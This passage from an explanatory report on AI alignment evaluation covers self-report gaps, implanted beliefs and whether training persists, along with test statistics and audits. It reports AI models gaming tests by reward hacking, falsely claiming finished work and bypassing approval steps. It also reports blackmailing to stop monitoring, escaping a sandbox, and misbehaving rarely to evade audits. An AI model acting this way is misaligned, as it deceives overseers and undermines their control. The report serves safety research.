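| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
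| The model's answer about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answer about "capable AI agents in general", with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in behavior. The models did no better when asked about themselves than about AI agents in general, so they seem to have been drawing on general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was to make the answers more flattering. For harmful behaviors, the models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

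More capable models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, were not detectably better at describing themselves, though the data can't rule out a small improvement. The researchers also finetuned four models on records of their own behavior. The models learned to make some narrow predictions, but the training also changed their behavior, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before finetuning.

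The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models on long agentic tasks, where they saw only the opening situation. It also measures whether a model can identify which situations bring out its faults, not whether a generally honest model describes itself as more honest than a dishonest one does. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes that second comparison, with little better results. Human raters and judge models largely agreed on how guarded each model was, but the models' own ratings of their guardedness correlated at −0.14 with the human ratings. Models that described themselves as wordy also did not reliably write more words.

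*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) looked at individual models and found that the relationship between what they said about themselves and how they acted varied by trait. For several traits, models that agreed more strongly with a statement about themselves tended to act on it less.

None of these experiments compared models before and after training on a constitution. Such training could make a model's self-descriptions more accurate, or it could just teach the model to give a better description of itself. A developer would have to measure behavior to find out which happened.

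### The same belief in two models

Implanted beliefs can have large effects on behavior. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI used them to test whether models try to please the grader even when their developers want something else. They took an early and a late checkpoint from an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and finetuned two copies of each on opposite sets of documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other swapped the two preferences. The documents did not describe how any AI responded, so the models had no behavior to imitate.

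The researchers then gave each model a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards task completion | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint clearly acted on what the documents had taught it. The early one trained on the same documents, but its behavior changed much less. Asking a model what the grader rewards would test whether it had learned the documents, but not how hard it would try to please the grader. This hardly matters for a claim about baking, because most people who ask for a recipe want the cake to turn out well. But a developer testing a claim about graders or oversight needs to know what the model is trying to achieve as well as what it believes.

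Højmark and colleagues also found in early experiments that models gave the expected answers to direct questions but often ignored their new beliefs during tasks. They therefore left out the ordinary web pages and the tag that usually keep models from mentioning an implanted fact in unrelated contexts. Those precautions apparently also kept the models from using the fact when it was relevant. Even without them, the models rarely recalled the facts in some coding environments.

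### A belief that passed every test

*Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) describes the clearest case of belief tests giving false reassurance. Its experiment concerns the broader misalignment that can develop when a model learns to reward hack. One remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable or even wanted. Anthropic compares the difference this makes to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

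Inoculation prompting only works if the developer controls the prompts used in training. Training on documents might have the same effect, by teaching the model that reward hacking is acceptable before it learns to do it. To test this, the researchers generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, about ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues typically used to teach a model one fact. The documents describe a world in which AI developers welcome reward hacking because it reveals flaws in their tests. One is a fictional magazine article dated 2035 about how the field came to see finding exploits as a foundation of trustworthy AI.

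After training Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, the researchers gave it four kinds of belief test:

| Kind of test | Examples |
|---|---|
| Direct questions | Give an opinion of reward hacking; judge an AI that reports a loophole in a game's scoring |
| Generality | Advise an engineer on qualifications for AI safety work; plan a way to find flaws in a system's specification |
| Robustness | Criticize its own answer and revise it; defend the belief in a four-turn debate |
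| Judging reward hacking | Say whether cheating answers from RL, presented as its own or another model's, show good behavior |

The model expressed the implanted belief much more often than the original Llama on all four. It kept expressing the belief when challenged and approved more of the cheating it would later learn.

The researchers then trained models with and without the documents on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The prompt described two ways to cheat. A model could end the program before the tests ran or write the expected outputs directly into the code. By the end of training, the reward hackers in both groups cheated nearly every time.

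The misalignment measure is the average of ten scores. Eight came from conversations with an automated auditor, and one came from the test in which the model can blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system. The tenth came from a test in which the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own role.

The four reward-hacking runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse. The five without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Of the 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, the actual division gave the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008, the lowest possible with so few runs. Models given an inoculation prompt instead of the documents learned to cheat without becoming broadly misaligned.

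Some of the misalignment was present before RL. Training on the documents alone raised the score on the monitoring test from about 0 to about 0.9, even though the model was passing its belief tests. The researchers don't know why, and others have criticized this kind of scenario as unrealistic. They therefore also calculated the average without it:

| Model | Before RL | After learning to reward hack | Increase |
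|---|---|---|---|
| Without the documents | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| With the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

On this measure, the increase during RL was about four times as large with the documents as without them. Further training alone does not explain the increase, because RL raised the score of the model with the documents only to 0.334 when the researchers fixed the tests so that cheating was impossible.

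The belief tests had weaknesses that may help explain why they missed this. Some questions were about the invented world, such as whether a standards body had published rules for testing AI specifications. A model can accept that the industry now welcomes reward hacking and still associate reward hacking with bad character. The researchers also did not probe the model's activations, so the experiment does not show that a test of internal representations would have failed too.

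### New associations and old ones

*Shallow Beliefs* attributes the failure to a link between cheating and bad character that Llama had probably learned in pretraining. The documents did not break that link, so learning to cheat still made the model behave like a bad AI. The documents may even have strengthened the link by discussing reward hacking and alignment together so often.

To test this explanation, the researchers tried to teach Llama an association it did not already have. They generated about 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) that described reward-hacking AIs as consequentialists, meaning that they judge actions by their results. Learning to reward hack made Llama noticeably more consequentialist only if it had first been trained on these documents. Training on the documents alone had no such effect, so the documents had changed what the model learned from RL, as the researchers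 intended.

This rules out the simplest explanation, that SDF is too weak to influence later training, since SDF succeeded here with less than a third as much text as in the failed experiment. But the distinction between new and old associations isn't entirely clear, because the first set of documents also tried to add a new link between reward hacking and helpfulness. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest that the strength of the old association and the precision of the documents could also matter.

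The experiment used one model and one set of coding problems, and it trained only a small set of added weights. Anthropic's constitutional training is probably much larger and might succeed where this failed. A developer relying on such training would still need evidence from behavior, because the belief tests also gave favorable results in the failed experiment.

### What a developer can conclude from a pass

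If a model passes a broad set of belief tests, the developer can conclude that it learned the content of the documents and can apply it to questions like those in the tests. For many facts, such as the terms of a refund policy, that may be most of what the developer needs. If the model later fails, the developer also has less reason to think it never learned the principle.

Correct answers to questions about beliefs do not show that a model will follow a principle when doing so conflicts with its task or its survival. They are also weak evidence of what the model will learn from later training. To establish either, the developer needs to test the model in situations where it has something to gain from breaking the principle.

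Failing a recall test doesn't prove that a model behaves badly either. Google DeepMind's example conversations improved safety while teaching the model much less about the traits it was supposed to have. A failure mainly shows that the documents did not work as intended, which is useful to know before running longer tests.

Like honeypots, belief tests become weaker evidence once a developer trains on them. Sutradhar and Roger used RL to reward their model for acting on a false fact without mentioning that the fact came from its prompt. The model's scores rose on several tests, but the researchers warn that those scores became harder to trust as evidence of belief.

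## Does a check passed early still hold after later training?

Training on documents usually comes before SFT and RL, which change the same weights. A test passed right after document training therefore applies to a checkpoint that no customer will use. Four studies from 2026 tracked the effects of document training through later training. The benefits lasted in one study, partly lasted in another, never clearly appeared in realistic tests in a third, and mostly disappeared in the fourth after training on 164 contrary examples.

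### Later training that pushes the same way

The most favorable result comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who prepared four checkpoints of a model from Claude's smaller Haiku line. One had trained only on generic conversations and agentic tasks, mostly math and coding. The other three had trained first on constitution documents and then each on a different set of conversations: the same generic set, a set about harmlessness, or a set in which the model answers questions about its values. The researchers ran RL on all four in environments that target harmlessness and tested them throughout the run with honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated alignment assessment.

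The models trained on documents kept their advantage through the end of RL. The checkpoint trained without documents also improved, so the RL was working, but it did not make up for the missing documents. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training reinforce each other.

This was an easy test of persistence, because the RL rewarded much the same behavior the documents encourage. The researchers chose the environments they thought most likely to reduce misalignment. A production run also includes a lot of RL on coding and other tasks, where the reward may be unrelated to the constitution or conflict with it. Anthropic's released models have been through such training and improved after the company adopted these methods, but they also changed in many other ways at the same time.

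### A lasting advantage and a rising rate

Cho, Tice and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Midtraining*, tested what happens when the later training has little to do with alignment. They trained four versions of a base model with 120 billion weights on documents about Anthropic's constitution, and a control version only on ordinary text. The four versions differed in document order and in whether the documents included explicit reasoning, but neither made much lasting difference. The researchers tested every version after midtraining, after SFT, and after further finetuning on grade-school math problems.

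The models trained on the constitution blackmailed less often than the control at all three stages, by 18.5, 18.7 and 17.5 percentage points. They also gave better answers to safety questions at every stage, including questions unlike the documents.

But all the models, including those trained on the constitution, blackmailed more after SFT than before it, even though the advantage over the control held steady. A developer could have relied on the early test to decide whether the documents are worth including, but not whether the model is safe to release, because that decision depends on the blackmail rate itself.

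Three other gains disappeared after SFT. Right after midtraining, the models trained on the constitution had done better than the control when a user pressed them over two turns, when two values conflicted, and when the test compared their behavior with and without monitoring. The researchers suggest that documents can durably change what a model does by default, but not how well it resists pressure. Their experiment included no RL, and its SFT stage was far smaller than the largest open post-training runs, so it doesn't show whether the remaining gains would survive RL or a larger SFT stage.

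Later training can also change which of two models looks better. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the amount of text about AI in their training data. On multiple-choice questions, a model given extra text about misbehaving AIs chose the bad option 51 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for a model given ordinary text. All the models then had the same SFT, followed by training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Afterwards, the model given the extra text did better than the ordinary one, so choosing between the two checkpoints on their early scores would have meant picking the one that ended up worse.

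The model that had read extra text about well-behaved AIs behaved best of the three before and after post-training. With a system prompt encouraging good behavior, it chose the bad option 9 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. However, the extra text included an average of about 2,800 documents written around each of these test questions. The result shows that what a model learns can persist through later training when the test closely matches what it was taught.

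### Reasoning training and realistic tests

OpenAI reused 230,000 documents from that collection in its experiment with a model similar to o4-mini. After SFT and RL on reasoning tasks, text about well-behaved AIs still gave an advantage on the multiple-choice questions, but made no clear difference in realistic chat and agentic tests.

The advantage on the multiple-choice questions survived reasoning training, so the documents may never have had much influence on situations unlike those they describe. It is also possible that they did and that reasoning training erased the effect. OpenAI's results do not show which explanation is right. If the effect faded, more documents later in training might restore it, but if it never reached realistic situations, the developer needs different documents.

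Blackmail was an exception. It was one of only two chat tests that separated the copy trained on good AIs from the copy trained on bad ones, and the copy trained on good AIs did better. Anthropic also found lasting benefits on blackmail tests, as did Cho and colleagues. These tests resemble fiction about AI, in which a machine faces shutdown and has a secret it can exploit. They may therefore be unusually sensitive to documents that change a model's predictions about how AIs behave. If so, much of the evidence that the benefits last comes from tests on which this method is especially likely to do well.

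### The trading-ship experiment

Baines and colleagues designed their world of AI clerks and trading crews to show which of two motives a model follows. A clerk can obey the charter, which never mentions money, or hire the cheapest crew. In one of their training examples, a voyage of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. Five crews bid, but only one, Kest, has the skill rating of at least 4 that the charter requires. Kest charges 40 coins to mobilize, 20 per sailor per day, and 65 for a specialty:

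40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405 coins.

The next cheapest crew, Uvara, would cost 510. Kest is the right choice under either motive, so the example doesn't show which one the clerk should have. If Kest charged 200 coins to mobilize, its total would be 565, and the two motives would lead the clerk to choose different crews.

The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion weights, on documents about clerks who follow the charter. They gave it general instruction training, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same crew. They also repeated the finetuning with 164 of the examples replaced by ones in which the clerk breaks the charter to save money. The table shows how often the model followed the charter when the motives conflicted.

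| Documents before finetuning | Followed the charter, no contrary examples | Followed the charter, 164 contrary examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text only | 37% | 5% |
| Charter documents, 190 million tokens | 90% | 13% |
| Charter documents, 1 billion tokens | 89% | 17% |

Five times as many tokens made the model only 4 points more resistant. The reverse experiment gave a similar but weaker result. A model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time, which fell to 46 percent after 164 examples that favored the charter.

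The 164 examples were only 2 percent of the set, but the other 8,028 fitted both motives equally well, so every example that distinguished the two motives favored profit. A developer who counts contrary examples as a share of all the data can badly underestimate their influence. The relevant comparison is with examples that favor the intended motive when the two conflict, and this set had none.

Adding some such examples did not fully solve the problem. With 80 percent ambiguous examples, 10 percent that favored the charter and 10 percent that favored profit, most of the documents' benefit still disappeared.

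Chat tests did not reveal the change. The researchers gave two models, one finetuned with the contrary examples and one without them, a 98-question quiz about the charter's clauses. They also asked how the models would pick a crew, and posed everyday dilemmas, such as whether to give an order to the supplier that a fairness policy favors or to a cheaper rival. The two models scored about equally well on the quiz, and their answers favored following rules about equally often.

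The difference did appear when the crew that the charter required became more expensive. The model without contrary examples kept choosing that crew, but with the contrary examples, its compliance dropped sharply as the price rose. A test in which following the rule costs almost nothing could therefore miss most of the damage.

The researchers also tried reminding Gemma 3 27B of the charter by name during the test, which made no significant difference. Listing the full rules in the prompt did raise compliance, so the model evidently could follow the rules when they were provided.

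The trading-ship result is probably near the pessimistic end of the range. Baines and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the email-agent test from Li and colleagues' work on model specs, replacing some of the example answers with ones that violated the spec. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing 2 percent of the answers raised misbehavior from 6 to 31 percent. Without the documents, the figure was 65 percent, so the documents still gave considerable protection. When 20 percent of the answers were replaced, misbehavior reached 67 percent, the same as in the original model. Qwen3-32B did not return to its original rate until 80 percent were replaced.

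One likely reason for the difference is that the remaining answers in the email experiment supported the spec with written reasoning, while most of the trading examples supported nothing in particular. The trading-ship experiment is also artificial, and the researchers trained most versions only once. But the loss of compliance appeared in all three models large enough to learn the charter from documents.

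### Rules that later training leaves out

An early result can stop holding even if later training includes no examples that contradict it. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", and trained models on documents about its rules. They then finetuned the models on correct solutions that used four of the rules but never another four, such as writing AND in capitals or separating the digits of large numbers with underscores. Nothing in the finetuning data suggested that the unused rules were wrong.

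The table shows how often the models used the four undemonstrated rules in problems designed to call for them.

| Model | Before finetuning | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

Meanwhile, GLM's use of the demonstrated rules rose from 76 to 91 percent. The documents still had an effect, since models that never read them almost never used the undemonstrated rules. But a developer who tested GLM before finetuning and reported 75 percent would have been off by 25 points after finetuning on only 1,024 examples.

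Scores for working code would not have shown this. The models solved more problems as finetuning went on, including problems whose reference solutions used the undemonstrated rules. But they did so mostly through workarounds, such as multiplying matrices with ordinary lists instead of the language's own operator. The researchers at first took the rising scores as a sign that the models were applying the rules.

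The trading clerks showed the same limit. After GLM was finetuned on examples that all followed the charter, its compliance was nearly perfect on the five clauses the examples demonstrated, but only 53 percent on the two that appeared only in the documents. An average over all seven would overstate its compliance on those two.

### RL in place of examples

The kind of later training matters as well as its content. Baines and colleagues replaced supervised finetuning on the ambiguous voyages with RL, using Gemma 4 26B. They needed a model that could reason reliably, so they added the weight changes that the documents had produced in the base model to the released chat model.

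When the models answered without written reasoning, the charter documents raised compliance by only 8 points, a much weaker effect than after SFT. With or without the documents, the models ended up choosing the cheapest crew slightly more than half the time. The reward could not have taught them to put cost above the charter, because both motives led to the same choice in every training example. The models probably came to favor cost during RL because that rule was simpler or closer to what they already tended to do.

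When the model reasoned in writing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage before RL, and that advantage shrank slightly over 256 steps of RL. The model often used the charter to narrow down its options, sometimes quoting phrases it had seen only in the documents, and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Someone who read only the first half of that reasoning would have thought the model was following the charter. The researchers could not tell whether the model had forgotten some rules or was ignoring them.

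RL does not always weaken undemonstrated rules. In a separate Python 4 experiment, a reasoning model started out using almost none of either the demonstrated or the undemonstrated rules. During RL, its use of the undemonstrated rules rose to around 20 percent and leveled off, while its use of the demonstrated rules passed 70 percent.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Documents | Later training | Model | What lasted | What did not |
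|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | The model's own constitution | RL on harmlessness | Haiku-class Claude | Better results on honeypots, values and audits | No reported losses |
| Cho and colleagues | Anthropic's constitution | SFT, then math | 120 billion weights | Less blackmail; better answers to safety questions | Gains under pressure and in value conflicts |
| OpenAI | Fictional scenarios about AIs | SFT and RL on reasoning | Similar to o4-mini | Better answers to questions close to the documents | No clear benefit in realistic tests |
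| Baines and colleagues | An invented charter | SFT with 2 percent contrary examples | About 110 billion weights | Knowledge and endorsement of the charter | Compliance when it costs money |

The direction of the later training best explains whether an early result lasts. Anthropic's RL supported the documents, Cho and colleagues' math problems were unrelated to them, and the contrary examples in the trading experiment opposed them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* offers the same explanation. It trained gpt-oss-20b on a constitution until the model followed the rules well, then used RL to reward breaking one of them. In the situations where RL rewarded the violation, the model soon broke the rule about as often as a model that had never trained on the constitution.

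Some of the training survived on simple writing tasks. Even after RL had taught the models to cheat on coding tasks, those trained on the constitution cheated about half as often as the original model on the writing tasks. But the direction of the reward did not fully predict which traits survived. The constitution also included preferences for certain cheeses and for American interests. The cheese preference mostly survived, while the pro-American one often faded, even in runs where part of the reward was for following the constitution.

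The distance between the documents and the test explains much of OpenAI's result. The type of document may explain some of it too, because a model may be less likely to apply a lesson to itself when the text is about AIs in general than when it is about the model's own constitution. This second explanation is a guess, since no one has run both kinds of document through the same later training.

Model size is a poor explanation. Gemma 3 4B learned nothing useful from the charter documents at any dose, so very small models may be unsuitable for these experiments. Above that size, results do not improve steadily with size. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used documents to teach a model that unsafe behavior belongs only in a specially marked context. They then finetuned it on harmful advice within that context and tested it outside. In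 a 120-billion-parameter model, the documents cut the rate of harmful advice from 49 to 21 percent. The effect did not carry over reliably to models with 30 and 550 billion parameters from the same family. Cho and colleagues used the same 120-billion-parameter base model, so their results might not carry over to the rest of the family either.

Behavior learned from grades can also weaken. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, used RL to reward traits such as honesty and caution, then finetuned the model to give bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model without RL. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the losses were nearly equal, at 0.31 and 0.35. The comparison model had skipped all of the RL, including the part that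 did not reward good traits, so any long RL run might have given similar protection. Behavior learned from grades may survive later training better than behavior learned from documents, but nobody has compared the two directly, and a developer who uses grades also has to recheck the model.

### What to recheck, and when

A review of the training documents stays valid because later training leaves the text unchanged, but any conclusion about the model can become outdated. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a 2026 survey, argues that developers should measure forgetting over the whole post-training pipeline instead of a single step. Many alignment studies stop before the end of that pipeline. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments did not test whether improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks, and *Shared SFT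 Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) calls this an important next question.

The four studies suggest checking before each new training stage. The developer can search the stage's data for examples that contradict the documents, and note which principles the data demonstrate and which they leave out. Problems like the 164 trading examples are easiest to catch at this point. For RL, the developer can ask what the reward favors when the task and a principle conflict.

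The checkpoint from each training stage needs a short test of behavior, with the same scenarios each time so that the scores are comparable. The test should prioritize principles that the new data never demonstrated, situations in which breaking a principle would have earned a reward, and situations in which obeying one requires a large sacrifice. Repeating a recall quiz adds little, because in the trading experiment the quiz gave nearly the same result for a model that followed the charter and one that had mostly stopped.

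Testing midway through a training stage makes it easier to tell when a problem began, but it can't replace testing at the end. *It's Just a Small Weapon* put models through 120 steps of RL that rewarded harmful answers. Halfway through, the models trained on a constitution gave harmful answers in 60 percent of tests, compared with 82 percent for the original model. By the end there was almost no difference. The constitution had slowed the change, but a developer who stopped testing halfway could have thought it had prevented it.

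Tests right after midtraining can also mislead because the model may not yet be able to do the task. Before finetuning on the trading task, GLM gave an unreadable answer in 26 percent of tests with the charter documents and in 57 percent without them. Low compliance at that point partly reflects a failure to answer in the right format. An early failure, like an early pass, is therefore not final, and a developer who rejects a set of documents because of an early failure may be discarding useful ones.

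To find out whether the documents still help, the developer also needs a copy of the model that was trained without them but had the same later training. This is feasible in a small experiment but rarely at full scale. For the model that will be released, the rate of bad behavior matters more than how much the documents changed it, and the developer has to run the full set of tests on the final checkpoint.

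A later update to the weights makes that checkpoint out of date as well. If a customer finetunes the model on a few thousand records of its own purchasing decisions, and some of them show staff ignoring a fairness rule to save money, the customer has nearly repeated the trading-ship experiment. The developer's earlier tests can't show whether the updated model still follows the rule.

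## What does it cost to check the finished model, and what can it show?

After training, a developer can run the model on staged tasks and count how often it misbehaves. The developer hopes to find no serious misbehavior, but finding none does not prove that the rate is zero. A model that leaks a confidential document on average once in 2,000 tasks has about a 61 percent chance of completing 1,000 test tasks without a leak.

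### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, so a failure on one does not change the chance of a failure on another. The chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives

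p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 percent. The probability that the model is safe also depends on how likely that seemed before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. If a developer ran 3,000 trials to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 and saw one failure, they would have to extend the test to a total of about 4,700 trials without seeing another.

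When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported results from a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. It had built the test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0 percent of the time. How much Astra's result rules out depends on the number of trials. Fifty trials with no failures would still be consistent with a true rate of about 6 percent, and 1,000 would be consistent with a rate of 0.3 percent. OpenAI added in a revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

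### What a tight bound costs

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that runs AI agents on standard tasks and tracks the costs, spent about $40,000 testing nine models on nine benchmarks. That paid for 21,730 runs, at about $1.84 each. The benchmarks test skills such as coding and using websites, not alignment, so this figure is only a rough guide to what a staged scenario with emails and tools might cost.

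| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $550 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $550,000 |

These prices are for one checkpoint, and the developer pays again after any further training that could change the behavior. Even the failure rate in the last row may be too high for a widely used product. If a model handles a million tasks a day, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten failures a day.

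The average also hides big differences between tasks. One pass through a set of 50 software bugs costs between $4 and $1,600, depending on the model and the scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools). The highest price works out to $32 per bug, or $96,000 for 3,000 runs. PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate machine learning papers, costs about $9,500 for 20 papers. At $475 per paper, 3,000 runs would cost about $1.4 million. Tight bounds are therefore most expensive for long, open-ended work, where an agent has the most opportunities to do something unexpected.

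Methods for shrinking benchmarks don't help much here. Some question-and-answer benchmarks can shrink by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order, but agent benchmarks have shrunk by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. The method for agents keeps the tasks that earlier agents passed between 30 and 70 percent of the time, because those best separate strong agents from weak ones. It drops the tasks that models nearly always pass, which a developer needs when looking for rare failures.

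### Trials that are not independent

Repeated runs of the same scenario provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in a web browser against prompt injection, in which an attacker puts text on a web page to try to take control of the model. The test made 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios, and none succeeded with the model's full safeguards on. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate below 0.27 percent with 95 percent confidence.

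The attempts almost certainly weren't independent. With the safeguards off, 29 succeeded, mostly against older models that take over some of Fable 5.1's requests, and all 29 were in the same 10 scenarios. If the successes had been scattered at random, they would have fallen in about 26 scenarios, so some scenarios are evidently much easier to exploit than others. If a developer counts each scenario as one trial, the bound becomes 3/110, or 2.7 percent, which is ten times as high. The right figure lies between that and the bound that treats every attempt as independent.

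A bound also covers only the kinds of situations the developer sampled. In a similar test with 40 coding scenarios, an automated attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 and its fallback models in 9 percent of attempts. A stronger version of the attacker, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 57 percent of attempts on the same scenarios. More runs with the weaker attacker would have made the 9 percent estimate more precise but would not have revealed the higher rate.

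The same applies to tests of alignment. If 3,000 clean runs all involve an AI that faces replacement, they bound the failure rate in similar situations, but not how often the model falsifies a report when a deadline is close.

### Telling a change from noise

Developers also test whether a training stage changed the model, which means comparing two noisy measurements. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined how such comparisons go wrong, though in mathematics rather than alignment. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions and recorded which problems it started or stopped solving. As a control, they ran the same tests on a copy without this training.

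When the researchers took one answer per problem, the untrained copy appeared to lose 9 of 200 problems and gain 6, although nothing about it had changed. Most of these false changes arose because servers process requests in batches, which can alter the output. In a direct test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed between two passes when the researchers sent many requests at once, but only 4 changed when they sent them one at a time. Taking 128 answers per problem and estimating a success rate removed nearly all the false changes, and the untrained copy then lost one problem and gained none.

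But this takes a lot of sampling. On the largest problem set, testing each training method took 128 answers to each of 1,163 problems at four checkpoints, or about 595,000 answers. The method that trains on majority votes used eight answers to each of 768 problems, or about 6,100 answers, to produce its training data, so testing it took nearly 100 times as many answers as training it.

One of the false results concerned safety. A test of refusals seemed to show that self-training had made the model refuse 10 percentage points less often, but the test was too small to support this. A control that cost $2 exposed the error. It is easy to see how such a drop can appear. If a model refuses 80 percent of harmful requests and a developer tests it twice on 50 independently chosen requests, the standard error of the difference is

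√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.08,

or 8 points, so a drop of 10 points would be unremarkable. With 1,000 requests, the standard error falls to 1.8 points. A developer who acts on the smaller test might repeat a stage of training to repair damage that never happened, or miss damage that did.

The controls added about $400 to the study, including $282 for repeating the training with different random seeds. The repeats were useful because one method lost between 0.55 and 1.53 problems for each one it gained, depending on the seed, so a single run could have made it look either beneficial or harmful. Developers are unlikely to train a frontier model three times to measure this variation, but testing an unchanged checkpoint several times is much more practical. A single repeat is not enough, though, because Xu and colleagues found that one of their corrected measures had an error rate of zero in one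 comparison of untrained models and 5.8 percent over 110 comparisons.

### Automated behavioral audits

Since rare failures take so many random trials to find, developers also search for them in situations designed to bring them out. In an automated behavioral audit, one model builds the situations and another judges what the tested model does. Anthropic started its audit of Mythos 5.1 from a largely handwritten list of about 2,100 scenario descriptions. The scenarios include attempts at misuse, opportunities for the model to misbehave, and routine work with simulated users.

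In each session, an investigator model sets up a scenario from a description. It can write the system prompt, play the user, and invent tools and their results, or give the tested model real tools on an isolated computer. It can also insert turns that the tested model never wrote, to see whether the model continues to behave that way. It can rewind the conversation and try something else, so one session can contain dozens of conversations. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving users and acting without required approval.

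The audit of Mythos 5.1 had about 4,100 sessions, up from 2,300 in the earlier version that *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes. Anthropic doesn't give a price, but suppose that the three models in a session together read a million tokens and write 100,000. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a session would cost $12, and 4,100 sessions would cost about $49,000, not counting staff time. The full alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1 took "many person-days of expert time", and experts read hundreds of transcripts themselves.

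The audit found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, and better than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. It was more likely than Opus 5 to accept unverifiable claims of authorization and to bypass approval steps. But it ignored explicit constraints and falsely claimed to have finished work less often than previous models. A developer can act on findings this specific, for example by adding training on false claims of authority.

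However, the scores depend on the mix of scenarios, which Anthropic chose to be revealing or dangerous rather than typical, so customers should not read them as expected failure rates. The company therefore uses them mainly to compare models. The audit is good evidence that Mythos 5.1 gets around approval steps more readily than Opus 5, but it can't show how often this will happen at a particular bank.

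Anthropic also lists situations that the audit covers poorly, including very long tasks, work with other AI agents, conversations in languages other than English, and tasks that the model can complete only by breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs. These gaps have mattered in practice. Outside evaluators, not Anthropic's internal tests, caught the recent cases in which Claude models reached real systems or files that they shouldn't have. In one of thousands of trials, an outside partner saw Fable 5.1 use a compiler to read files outside its sandbox. The partner then searched its older records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing unnoticed.

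Running more sessions would not solve very rare behavior. A behavior that appears in one session in 10,000 would be absent from a 4,100-session audit about two times in three. When Mythos 5 reviewed a draft of the assessment at Anthropic's request, it pointed out thin coverage of certain rare but serious behaviors. Anthropic replied that no feasible number of investigations could characterize some behaviors well, and that this is an inherent limitation of behavioral tests.

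A model that wanted to avoid detection could exploit this by misbehaving only once in many thousands of opportunities. Anthropic tested whether its models can do something similar by asking them to take a harmless action, such as using a particular variable name, 1 percent of the time. When the prompt supplied a source of randomness or a way to generate it, Mythos 5.1 took the action at a low rate. When it had to find randomness by itself, it never took the action in 4,000 samples. By the rule of three, its rate was below about 1 in 1,300, so it does not yet seem able to use this strategy without help.

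Tests before release can't rule out rare failures, so developers also monitor the model in use. OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. The company also monitors full records of internal use, including the model's reasoning.

### When the model recognizes the test

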